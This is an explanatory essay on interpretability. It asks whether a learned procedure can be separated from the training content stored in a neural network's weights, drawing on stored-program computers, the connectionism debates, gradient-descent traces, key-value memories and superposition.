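# Operations and content in neural network weights, and whether a learned algorithm can be separated from its training data

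## Programs, data and the weights of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting each weight a little to bring the output closer to the right one. The same weights let a trained network carry out procedures, such as adding two numbers, and supply facts, such as the capital of Poland. In a conventional program, a procedure and the data it works on are separate, and an engineer can copy, inspect or replace either one alone. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, do not yet know whether they can similarly extract a learned procedure from the weights without the examples that produced it.

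Consider a short program that returns the capital of a country:

```
capitals = {"France": "Paris", "Myanmar": "Yangon", "Poland": "Warsaw"}

def capital(country):
    return capitals[country]
```

The first line is a table of facts. The last two lines are an operation that finds the entry for a given name and returns the value beside it. When Myanmar's government moved from Yangon to Naypyidaw in the 2000s, a programmer had to correct only one entry and could leave the function unchanged. The same function would also work on a table of American states. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", but its file contains no identifiable table of capitals and no row for Myanmar.

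### The stored-program computer

Ordinary computers also hold program and data in one place, so the contrast has little to do with where things are kept. The idea of storing program and data together has a theoretical ancestor in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which describes an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. For each internal condition of the machine and each symbol on the current square, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next condition.

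Turing then encoded the table as text. A machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever needs four rules, and Turing's code turns these into one 47-digit integer, in which the digit 7 ends each rule. A universal machine with such a description at the start of its tape prints the same sequence as the machine described. Turing pictured the rules as things that could be "taken out and exchanged for others". So even when a program is written as a single large number, its rules can be changed separately. For example, the third rule can be changed by rewriting the digits between the second and third 7s.

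The "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which circulated under John von Neumann's name in 1945, described an electronic computer that would keep code and data in one memory. (How much of the draft was von Neumann's own work is still disputed.) *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) attributes this choice to practical reasons. Users of an earlier machine, ENIAC, had set up each problem with cords, plugs and switches. Von Neumann expected the data to need a memory of unprecedented size and the code to need little space by comparison, so a shared memory would simplify the machine. The draft calls it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". J. Presper Eckert, who designed ENIAC with John Mauchly, added in 1946 that the balance between program and data varies from problem to problem, and that a shared memory lets the user decide how to divide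 the space. Mauchly also pointed out that one set of instructions could now modify another.

Nothing in a cell of such a memory marks its number as an instruction or as data. The two are distinguished by the addresses of their cells, which the program uses to specify what to read. An engineer who knows the layout can overwrite the cell that holds "Yangon" and be sure that no instruction has changed. A program that rewrites its own instructions also does so one addressed cell at a time.

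The weights of a trained network lack a known layout, a map from addresses to what the numbers represent. This isn't simply because they belong to a network. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that ordinary digital computers are very large networks of logic gates, and he counts them among the neural networks that compute in the classical way.

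### One name through a small transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits a complete one into a 200-line script. The script trains a network on a list of first names and then generates new ones. According to *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a class exercise about the script, the network has 4,192 weights, which the exercise provides as a downloadable file, and the list has 32,033 names. Large models are built the same way but have far more weights. In *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*, Willison noted in 2023 that a Llama model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file.

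Suppose the name is "emma", the input so far is "em", and the network has to predict the next letter. The script uses 27 tokens, the units of text that a language model handles. These are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. The script looks up a row of 16 weights for the letter m and another row for its position, then adds the two. The sum is a vector, a list of 16 numbers that represents m at that position.

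The vector then enters an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier letters. Three matrices (grids of weights) turn it into three new vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The script has already computed keys and values for the start marker and the letter e. To score each position t, it multiplies the matching entries of q and k_t, adds the products and divides the sum by a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Four attention heads do this separately, each on four of the 16 numbers. Another matrix combines their outputs, and the layer adds the result to the vector it started from.

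The feed-forward layer then handles each position alone. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces every negative number by zero, shrinks the result back to 16 and adds it on:

x ← x + W₂ · max(0, W₁ · x)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ together hold 2,048 of the network's 4,192 weights. A last matrix turns the vector into 27 scores, which softmax converts into probabilities for the next letter. Every number the script computes on the way from "em" to those probabilities, including those in the keys, values and shares, is an activation, which means it is specific to this input.

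Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Here it is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the letter that really came next. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly over the 27 tokens, for a loss of about 3.3. The script works out, for every weight w, how steeply the loss L rises or falls as w changes, and then moves each weight a small step downhill. This is gradient descent:

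w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (Karpathy uses Adam, a variant that also keeps running averages of past slopes.) After 1,000 steps the loss is down to about 2.37, by the figures in The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). That corresponds to a typical probability of 9% for the correct letter, up from 4%. Each step uses one name, so roughly 31,000 entries on the list never touch the weights at all.

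A network's training distribution is the kinds of input it is trained on and how often each occurs. This network is trained on first names, spelled in lower-case letters. The handwritten code depends little on the training distribution. Commenters on Karpathy's page, for example, describe versions that generate emoji stories and melodies. Those networks have much the same program text but quite different weights, so almost nothing they learned in training is in the program text.

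### What stays and what changes with the input

A trained network does have one clear boundary, between its weights and its current input. Before each new name, Karpathy's script creates empty lists for the keys and values, while the weights carry over from the name before. Once training is over, the script only reads the weights. They then correspond to the rules on the universal machine's tape, and the current input corresponds to the data. Anyone can change either one without changing the other. If a user pastes a table of countries and capitals into a chatbot's prompt, the chatbot's network holds that table as activations, and the user can correct the line for Myanmar by retyping it.

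The difficulty concerns the other body of data, the examples already used in training. Training carries information from these examples into the weights. An example produces activations, the activations determine the slopes, and the slopes change the weights. The script then discards both the activations and the example. The finished network contains no list of names, only 4,192 numbers that were adjusted by training on the names. A comment in Karpathy's script gives the purpose of these numbers as "to store the knowledge of the model", and the script later uses the same numbers as multipliers in each step of the calculation. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* likewise states that the weights of large models "contain the model's knowledge and process inputs".

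The rows for single letters are a partial exception, since the row for m is easy to find. But its 16 numbers affect the model's output only through matrices that also multiply the rows of every other token.

Without a layout to consult, researchers find out what a part of a network does by experiment. The basic experiment is ablation, in which they switch a part off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see which behavior suffers. In the program for capitals, ablation would quickly show what each part does, because deleting the row for Poland would remove one answer, while deleting the function would remove them all. In a network the result is harder to interpret. If "Warsaw" disappears when a researcher switches off an attention head, the answer depended on that head, but the head may have stored the fact, fetched it from elsewhere, or merely supplied something that later layers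 need for any answer.

A related method, which copies an activation from one run into another, has provided some evidence of something like capital(country) inside a real model. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) examines GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019. At layer 19, the feed-forward layer adds an output that changes the vector for the current position from representing Poland to representing Warsaw. When the researchers saved that output and added it to a run in which the vector represented China, "Beijing" became the top prediction, even where the surrounding text was a meaningless repeated pattern.

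The saved vector behaves like a call to the function with the country left blank. But it was an activation, so the experiment moved the operation between two runs of one network without removing anything from the weights. The experiment also did not isolate the table of capitals. There is no reason to expect a vector computed for Poland to contain Beijing, so the pairing of China with its capital presumably lies elsewhere in the weights.

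### Why people want to separate them

The question matters partly for practical reasons. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) points out that a network may need repair, compression or merging with another after its training data are gone, when only the weights are left to work on. An engineer might also want to copy one learned skill into a network that lacks it. Direct edits to weights can already have large effects. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarizes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which the language model GPT-6 Astra rewrote 131,072 of the roughly 0.8 billion weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. It is unclear from the score alone whether the edit added a procedure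 or released one that was already there.

Others want to check a procedure before relying on it. A reader can go through capital(country) line by line, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed extracting what networks learn as code that a computer can verify. Reading the weights directly is a poor substitute so far. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and with no tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the model correctly sorted the outputs into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the outputs, the model found the two groups again but named the classes in their usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. These were mostly single runs with one model. The output weights showed which classes resemble each other,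 but which output means "truck" is a convention of the labeled photographs, and the model seems to have filled it in from memory.

A company may also need to delete private or dangerous information from a model while keeping its skills. In the program for capitals, this means deleting a row. Karpathy has gone further and called for a "cognitive core", a small model that can still reason but drops most of its memorized facts.

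A program is also easier to trust on new inputs. Anyone reading the function capital(country) can see that it will treat a country added tomorrow just as it treats Poland. Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together fix its behavior on every possible input. In principle, that behavior can be worked out from them, but doing so is difficult, and more so for larger networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that GPT-6 Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457.

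Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave the same model 1,461 problems in building, altering and analyzing small networks, and let it write and run its own analysis programs. It solved all 448 problems in which the supplied weights alone determine the answer. It solved 514 of the 742 in which the answer depends on how a network behaves on real data that the model did not receive, such as photographs held back from training. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample from the hardest tasks, so these figures may soon be out of date. Some of the gap must also come from the missing data rather than from the weights themselves, but anyone who receives a trained network without its training data is in the same position.

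## What it means for operations and content to be entangled

An operation is a transformation that a network can apply to many different items, such as finding the capital of whichever country comes up. Content is information about particular items that training has stored in the weights, such as the pairing of Poland with Warsaw. The two are entangled when nobody can remove, copy or change one in the weights independently of the other. The word "entangled" can express four different claims, which have different consequences for extracting a learned procedure from a network.

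### Four claims and their tests

The weakest claim is that the operation and the content are stored in the same weights. A researcher can test this by setting weights to zero and trying to remove one while keeping the other. If some group of weights serves only the fact about Poland, zeroing that group deletes "Warsaw" and leaves "Paris" in place. If no group can be zeroed to remove the fact without also damaging the operation, the two share weights.

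Overlap is a stronger claim. A change to a network can raise some weights and lower others in fixed proportions, and such a pattern of changes is a direction in the space of all possible weights. Two directions can involve the same weights and still be independent, just as walking north-east makes no progress north-west, even though both routes lead partly north. The operation and the content overlap if their directions partly coincide, so that a change along one also alters the other. The natural test is to add the pattern that seems to carry the operation to a second network and check whether "Warsaw" comes with it.

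The operation may also work only for some content. A network might give the right capitals for fifty countries through a mechanism that relies on something peculiar to those fifty. Researchers can check this by testing the operation on new items, such as an invented country whose capital they have supplied.

The most radical claim is that there is no fact about where the operation ends and the content begins. To test this, a researcher can propose a boundary, replace everything on the content side with other content, such as American states and their capitals, and run the rest unchanged. If the operation works on the new content, there is good reason to treat the boundary as real. A failure is evidence only against that boundary, so no single experiment can establish that there is none. The claim would gain support if several incompatible boundaries passed the test equally well, which could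 happen because more than one description of an algorithm can fit the same network.

### Hard cases

These definitions are hard to apply even to ordinary programs. A compiler, which translates program text into machine instructions, often writes constants directly into those instructions. An instruction to add 7 may consist of some bits that mean "add" followed by some bits for 7, and a programmer who knows the format can change the 7 to a 9. But the compiler may turn multiplication by 10 into two shifts and an addition, because 10x = 8x + 2x and a binary machine can multiply by 8 or 2 by shifting digits to the left. No part of the resulting code contains the number 10, and multiplying by 7 instead would require different instructions, perhaps for 8x − x.

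The source text keeps the operation "multiply by a constant" separate from the constant, but the compiled version does not. The compiled version still works for every x, so its operation depends on the 10 but not on x. Asking whether a program or a network is entangled therefore makes little sense without naming an operation and some content.

In the programming language Lisp, code is also data. The expression (+ 2 3) is both an instruction to add and a list of three items. A program can use Lisp's built-in list functions to replace the plus sign with a multiplication sign, then run the result. The plus sign is an operation when Lisp runs the list and content when another function reads it. As in the stored-program computer, the pieces can still be separated cleanly.

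A multiplication table up to 10 × 10 gives the same hundred answers as a rule for multiplying, so no one could tell from those answers alone which had produced them. Asking for 12 × 13 would show the difference, because the table has no entry for it. In long multiplication, however, the table is plainly content. A person can replace the memorized single-digit sums and products with their base-8 versions, follow the same procedure of columns and carries, and get correct products in base 8.

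Finally, suppose a woman knows 7 × 8 = 56 by heart and works out 7 × 16 by doubling it. If she forgets the 56, she may fail on 7 × 16 even though she can still double. Or she may work out the 56 from 7 × 7 + 7, and then her answers will not show that she forgot anything. Ablation has the same two complications. A network may lose an answer because the operation lost an input, or still give the answer because it computed it another way.

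### The argument from shared storage

A tempting argument leads from shared storage to the conclusion that a learned algorithm is stuck where it is:

1. The same weights store many items and compute with them.
2. Whatever serves both purposes cannot be divided between them.
3. So nobody can take an algorithm out of the weights.

The first premise was a central idea of connectionism, a movement that gained ground in the 1980s and explained thinking through networks of simple units. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland held that knowledge is in the connections. They pointed out that in most earlier models of memory, retrieval meant finding a stored pattern and copying it into a working area. A connectionist network stores only connection strengths, which can produce the patterns again, so its knowledge is part of the processing and is not looked up in a separate step. *Connectionism,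 Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky as writing that people usually regard the weights as encoding a system's knowledge, and that in this sense the weights also play the role of the program.

The second premise is much weaker, and one of Rumelhart and McClelland's own demonstrations counts against it. They described a network with four input units for the sight of an object, four output units for its smell, and 16 weights between them. One grid of 16 numbers makes the sight of a rose produce its smell, and another does the same for a steak. Adding the two grids gives a single network that makes both associations, in which every weight is the sum of a rose number and a steak number. But anyone who knows the steak grid can subtract it and get the rose grid back exactly.

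The same thing can happen with an operation and a fact. Take a network with two inputs, two outputs and four weights. Its operation is to double whatever it receives, and its one item of content is an exception: for the input (1, 1) it should give (4, 0). These weights do the job:

```
 3   1        2   0         1    1
-1   1    =   0   2    +   -1   -1
```

The top row on the left means that the first output is three times the first input plus the second input. The input (1, −1) is doubled correctly to (2, −2), but (1, 1) gives (4, 0) instead of (2, 2). Setting weights to zero cannot remove this exception and keep the doubling, because doubling needs a 2 in the top-left and bottom-right corners, where the network has a 3 and a 1. So the operation and the content are stored in the same weights. But subtracting the last grid removes the exception completely and leaves a network that doubles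 every input.

Because of overlap, a stored item can also disturb an operation on inputs that only resemble the item. In this example, the input (1, 0) gives (3, −1) instead of (2, 0), because (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the exception partly applies to it.

Finding the split is harder when only the numbers 3, 1, −1 and 1 are known, because they can be split in endless ways. For instance, the same weights are also the sum of a grid that triples the first input and leaves the second alone, and a grid that makes a quarter-turn. A requirement about form can narrow the options to one. If the operation must scale all inputs equally and the stored item must respond to a single direction of input, then doubling plus the exception is the only solution. That requirement comes from a view of what operations and stored items are like, not from the weights alone. Real networks also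 have steps between their grids that are not simple sums, and they often hold more features than they have dimensions (superposition), which makes some overlap unavoidable. Subtraction may then work only roughly.

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because it depends on the assumption that extracting an algorithm means cutting it out of the network. An engineer could instead work out which steps the network follows and write them as a new program, without changing the weights.

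### Operations that respond only to structure

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an influential account of what it takes for an operation to be independent of content. They compared two imaginary machines that infer A from "A and B". One, which they called Classical, writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, the machine writes P. The same rule applies whatever P and Q are, so the machine derives (A∨B∨C) from (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F). This works because the expression for the whole contains the expression for each part, and the machine responds to that arrangement.

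Their connectionist machine has a node labeled "A&B" with a connection to a node labeled "A". When the first node becomes active, so does the second. The machine would behave the same if someone relabeled every node. No part of the "A&B" node stands for A, and inferring C from "C&D" requires separate nodes and a separate connection. In terms of the four claims, this machine's operation works only for some content. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed human thought could not work this way, because people who can think one thought can generally think others with related contents.

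They added that spreading a node over many units would not help, since a pattern can have many physical parts without any of them standing for anything. But they also accepted that a network can implement a Classical machine, so their contrast cannot determine which kind of machine a particular trained network is. Finding out requires looking at the network, or at least testing it on new items.

Smolensky replied that they had underestimated distributed patterns, and he already had a construction to support this. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "P and Q", the roles are the left and right positions. Each role and each filler has its own pattern of activations. To bind a filler to a role, Smolensky multiplies each number in the filler's pattern by each number in the role's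 pattern. He then adds the results for all the roles together on the same units.

Suppose that the left role has the pattern (2, 1) and the right role has the pattern (1, 1), and write p and q for the patterns of the two fillers. The network then represents "P and Q" with two lists of numbers:

2p + q  and  p + q

Each list mixes both fillers, but subtracting the second list from the first gives p, whatever p and q are. A network can do this subtraction with fixed weights of 1 and −1, which contain no information about either filler. The step from "P and Q" to P is therefore an operation that works on any content, even though no unit is reserved for P.

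Smolensky's method requires the role patterns to be linearly independent, which means that no role's pattern is a combination of the others, but they need not be separate. If the roles had the patterns (1, 1) and (2, 2), both lists would be p + 2q, and no operation could recover p from them. As roles are added, their patterns become harder to tell apart and the representation gradually degrades. Smolensky also shows that Lisp's car, cdr and cons correspond to operations of this kind. The construction proves that distributed networks can have such operations, but it doesn't show whether training produces them, which may differ from one network to the next.

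Nine years later, Fodor (1997) still rejected Smolensky's patterns as a solution, describing them in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* as encodings of Classical structures. The dispute is partly about what counts as a part of a structure. The 1988 definition requires the symbol A to be physically present in "A&B" and to help cause what the machine does next. In Smolensky's lists, p can be recovered but isn't present on its own. That difference matters for a theory of the mind, but an engineer who wants to extract or reuse the operation only needs to be able to recover p.

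### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues tested the idea of inseparable content on a small network. They trained Network A to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They coded each sentence as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Sixteen input units fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit, so the network had 68 weights, plus five adjustable constants called biases. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B in the same way on those sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

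The two networks differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any part of Network B that represented the extra sentence. They argued that this conflicts with the everyday idea of belief. People assume that someone can forget a single fact, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that one belief can influence a decision while another plays no part. In Network A, nearly every weight contributes to many judgments, so they thought it made no sense to ask which stored sentence produced a given judgment. They concluded that if human memory were like this, beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them would not exist, but they did not claim that human memory is like this.

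Network A did more than store a list, since it correctly answered "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. The codes for dogs, cats and fish each differ from the others in four digits, so any grouping of cats with dogs had to come from training. The same 73 numbers held the sixteen answers and whatever let the network apply them to new sentences.

Ramsey and colleagues reported the most damaging objection from their critics in their 1990 paper. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, making it hard to locate by looking at the memory, but someone who understands the system can still erase that sentence alone. A network might likewise keep its sentences separate in a way nobody has noticed. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument,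 but they left it to their critics to show that it was likely.

Training changed the network in many places to add "Fish have eggs", but the paper's table of codes shows that a local edit could have added the same answer. Every property in the original sixteen sentences has a code that starts with two zeros, while the code for "eggs" starts with two ones. The eight weights from those two input units therefore have no effect on any of the sixteen judgments. An editor could adjust just these eight weights in Network A until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activations as "Fish have gills". The network would then call the new sentence true, and its answers to the original sixteen sentences and to "Cats have legs" would not change.

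This edit would also affect the network's answer to whether dogs have eggs, and it works only if the new word has its own digits. To remove "Dogs have fur", an editor would have to change weights that other sentences also use, and would need something closer to the subtraction in the doubling example. The original edit also doesn't address the complaint that stored sentences cannot be active one at a time. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel responded to this complaint with a model in which, they said, distributed representations do act separately. The debate then turned to whether the separately active parts of that model were really distributed.

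Another reply is that a description at one level can omit things that exist at another. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case with quantum physics, which has no terms for tables and chairs but gives no reason to deny that they exist. Similarly, a list of weights without an entry for the belief that dogs have fur might still completely describe something that has that belief. The comparison weakens the inference that there is no boundary because none is visible in the weights. But it does not identify a boundary, and an engineer who wants to delete one fact still has to find the change that deletes it.

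### Memory that later computations can read

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King made a related criticism in their book *Memory and the Computational Brain*. According to the summary in Brain Science Podcast's *Memory*, they argue that computation needs a memory that a system can write to and read from, and that neural-network models leave it out. This property is close to what the swap test looks for, because the same operation can fetch and use whatever a readable memory holds.

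Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, illustrates the point with desert ants. An ant keeps track of its position by adding up the direction and length of every step. When it finds food, it stores its current position as the food's location, and it reverses the same quantity to get the route home. One stored item serves several computations, and each computation works for any position. Gallistel adds that an animal storing a fact cannot foresee what it will later need the fact for. For example, a person asked to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to the preschool answers by using remembered distances and waiting times that they did not store for that purpose.

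Gallistel believes that brains keep such quantities in molecules inside cells rather than in the connections between them. This is a minority view, and *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) objects that the mechanisms neuroscientists already recognize may well be powerful enough. The requirement does not depend on where brains keep their memories. It also applies unevenly to a transformer, because the keys and values form a readable memory for the current input, but the training data left only weights. A language model can sometimes get around this by writing a fact out. Once it has written "Warsaw", later steps can read the word like any other input, so operations that work on text can use a fact that was in the weights.

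## How training writes examples and procedures into the same numbers

Each training step adds a grid of small numbers to each weight matrix, so the finished matrix is its starting value plus the sum of these additions. Both the network's general operations and the individual items it has memorized come from this sum. We can work out by hand when storing an item will damage an operation.

### The trace of one example

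Take one layer with weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx. Its output number i is

y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + …

A small change in the weight W_ij therefore changes y_i by x_j times as much, and has no effect on the other outputs. If g_i is the slope of the loss as y_i changes, the slope as W_ij changes is g_i x_j. Gradient descent subtracts η times this slope from each weight. With e = −ηg, called the error signal, the whole step is

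W ← W + e xᵀ

The term e xᵀ is an outer product, a grid with the number e_i x_j in row i and column j. It is the trace that this example leaves in the layer. After T steps from a starting value W₀,

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

and the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x) e₁ + (x₂·x) e₂ + … + (x_T·x) e_T

The dot product x₁·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is large when two long vectors point in similar directions and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

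So the layer behaves exactly as if it kept every input from training, compared the new input with each of them, and added up the old error signals, each scaled by how closely its input matched. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer and credit the mathematics to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early one-layer network. The dual form describes only one layer at a time. In the deeper layers, the x's are activations that earlier layers computed during training, with weights that have since changed. The dual form also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the variant in Karpathy's script, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps aren't exact outer products.

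To test whether the comparison with past inputs helps explain a network's outputs, Irie and colleagues trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and saved all 384,000 inputs that each layer received. The network had about 1.3 million weights, while the saved inputs came to roughly 900 million numbers. For each test image, they summed the dot products with the saved inputs separately for each class. When the network classified an image correctly, the class with the highest total in the last layer was the right one 85% of the time. When the network was wrong, that class matched its wrong answer 60% of the time and the true answer 21% of the time. The totals leave out the error signals, which also affect the output, so a perfect match was unlikely.

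They repeated the exercise with a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. One sentence about a warship began "Her principal". Its closest matches in the training data were sentences about other warships that contained "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary". A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them.

### Storing an exception to a rule

A general operation can come from just a few traces. Start with two inputs, two outputs and all four weights at zero, and train on two examples of doubling: (1, 0) gives (2, 0), and (0, 1) gives (0, 2). If the loss is half the squared error and η = 1, the two steps produce

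```
2   0        0   0        2   0
0   0   +    0   2   =    0   2
```

These weights double every input, and in this simple case the operation is separate from its training data. Training on (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have produced the same four numbers, so nobody could tell from the weights which pair of examples the network was trained on.

Now add one exception: the input (0.6, 0.8) should give (0, 0). The network currently answers (1.2, 1.6), so the error signal is (−1.2, −1.6), and one more step gives

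```
2   0       -0.72  -0.96        1.28  -0.96
0   2   +   -0.96  -1.28   =   -0.96   0.72
```

This is the smallest change that fits the exception, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the weights. But the network now turns (1, 0) into (1.28, −0.96) instead of (2, 0). The dot product of (1, 0) with the exception is 0.6, so the network adds 0.6 times the error signal to its answer. The input (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to the exception, so the network still doubles it correctly to (1.6, −1.2), even though all four weights have changed. As with the exception for (1, 1) in the previous section, the damage depends on how much an input overlaps with the exception, measured here by the dot product.

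In two dimensions, most directions overlap, because only one line is orthogonal to any given direction. Overlap is usually much smaller in high dimensions. Two random vectors of length 1 with 1,024 entries have a typical dot product of about 0.03, so storing one random exception in a doubling network of that size would shift the answer to another random input by about 3%. With 100 exceptions, the shift grows to about 31%. If 1,024 exceptions in independent directions should all give zero, the only matrix that fits is zero everywhere, which removes the doubling entirely.

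Training a network on new data can make it much worse at what it learned before. Irie and colleagues trained their MNIST network further on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with the same ten output labels, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It labeled one clear image of a 1 as class 3, the class for dresses, and the saved dress pictures had large dot products with that image. A network of the same size reached 97% on digits and 87% on clothing when it trained on both together, so the drop wasn't caused by a lack of capacity. In mixed training, later steps can correct the damage that earlier ones do.

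The dual form also shows that subtracting every trace of the clothing pictures from every layer would undo the damage and restore the original digit classifier exactly. However, this requires a record of the training run, which is far larger than the network. The finished matrix alone can be split into outer products in many ways, and most of the resulting pieces correspond to no training example. Researchers can still look for a useful split, as do Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, who rank the pieces by how sharply the loss curves along them.

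### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A sum of outer products can also store a table. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues in which one matrix stores how likely each token is to follow each other token. The matrix contains one outer product for each pair of tokens, weighted by the logarithm of that probability. Multiplying the matrix by a token's vector gives scores for what comes next. The rest of the table interferes little because the vectors for different tokens are nearly orthogonal.

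A transformer's feed-forward layer, with its two matrices, is more complicated. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat it as a list of memories. Each memory has a key k_i, which is a row of the first matrix, and a value v_i, which is the matching column of the second. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

max(0, k₁·x) v₁ + max(0, k₂·x) v₂ + …

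This resembles the dual form, except that the keys and values are trained weights. Each key mixes traces from many training examples.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, which has 4,096 of these memories in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 pieces of training text that scored highest and asked graduate students to describe any pattern that appeared in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to descriptions of television shows. Patterns in lower layers mostly concerned wording, and those in upper layers mostly concerned topics. These labels cover only the strongest responses, and only one person labeled each key.

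The values are less like entries in a table. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the text that scored highest on the key. Agreement was close to zero in the first ten layers and reached about 3.5% in the upper ones, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the prediction of every single memory in it. The layer therefore usually blends hundreds of partial matches instead of taking its prediction from one memory. When one memory did agree with the layer, the predicted token was often a common word such as "the".

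*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward memories with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to pick out features, and finds the memories almost as easy to interpret. Models can also store facts outside their feed-forward layers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed these layers entirely from some models. After enough training, those models stored nearly as many facts per weight as the others, using their attention matrices instead.

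### Superposition

Nearly orthogonal directions also let a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a list of features into a few numbers and then reconstruct the list. One network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

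*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of why rarity matters. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 0 or 1, and a network stores only h = f₁ − f₂. It can recover the first as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in one input in 400. The max operation, which removes negative numbers, is needed because the best purely linear readout explains only half of each feature's variation.

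Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model might have room for very many features. They warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The same kind of toy network can use this room to store individual examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained networks to compress 10,000 rare features into two numbers, using training sets of different sizes. With few examples, the network gave each example its own direction, and the examples formed a neat polygon while the features were scattered without any obvious order. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network mostly ignored the rest. At training set sizes between these two, test error rose before falling again.

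In a follow-up published with the paper, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example and four general features, and the example took the place of a fifth. Jermyn also found that networks this small switched from storing examples to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, did not change when the switch happened.

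The theory of superposition was originally motivated by the observation that many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. In one of several later corrections to the theory, Shi and colleagues explain that this observation is not enough to show superposition. Two features in two dimensions can be orthogonal and still both affect each neuron if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Rotating the axes to align with the features separates them completely, so some apparent entanglement comes only from the choice of coordinates.

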